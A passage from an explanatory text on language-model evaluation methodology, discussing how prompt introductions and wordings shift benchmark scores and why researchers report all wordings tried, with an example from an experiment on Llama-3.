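Model A scores from 81% to 88% and the other model from 79% to 86%, but model A is 2 or 3 points ahead with every introduction. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on which of these introductions the researcher uses, though it could still depend on the choice of adjectives. As with other items that share words, an estimate of the uncertainty has to keep all five scores for each pair together.

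Researchers should choose their prompt wordings before they see the results, or report the results for every wording they tried. In Ide and colleagues' experiment, the base version of Llama-3 averaged 73.6% across five wordings of the yes-or-no question, but reached 77.8% with the best one. Reporting only the best wording would have raised the model's score by 4.2 points.
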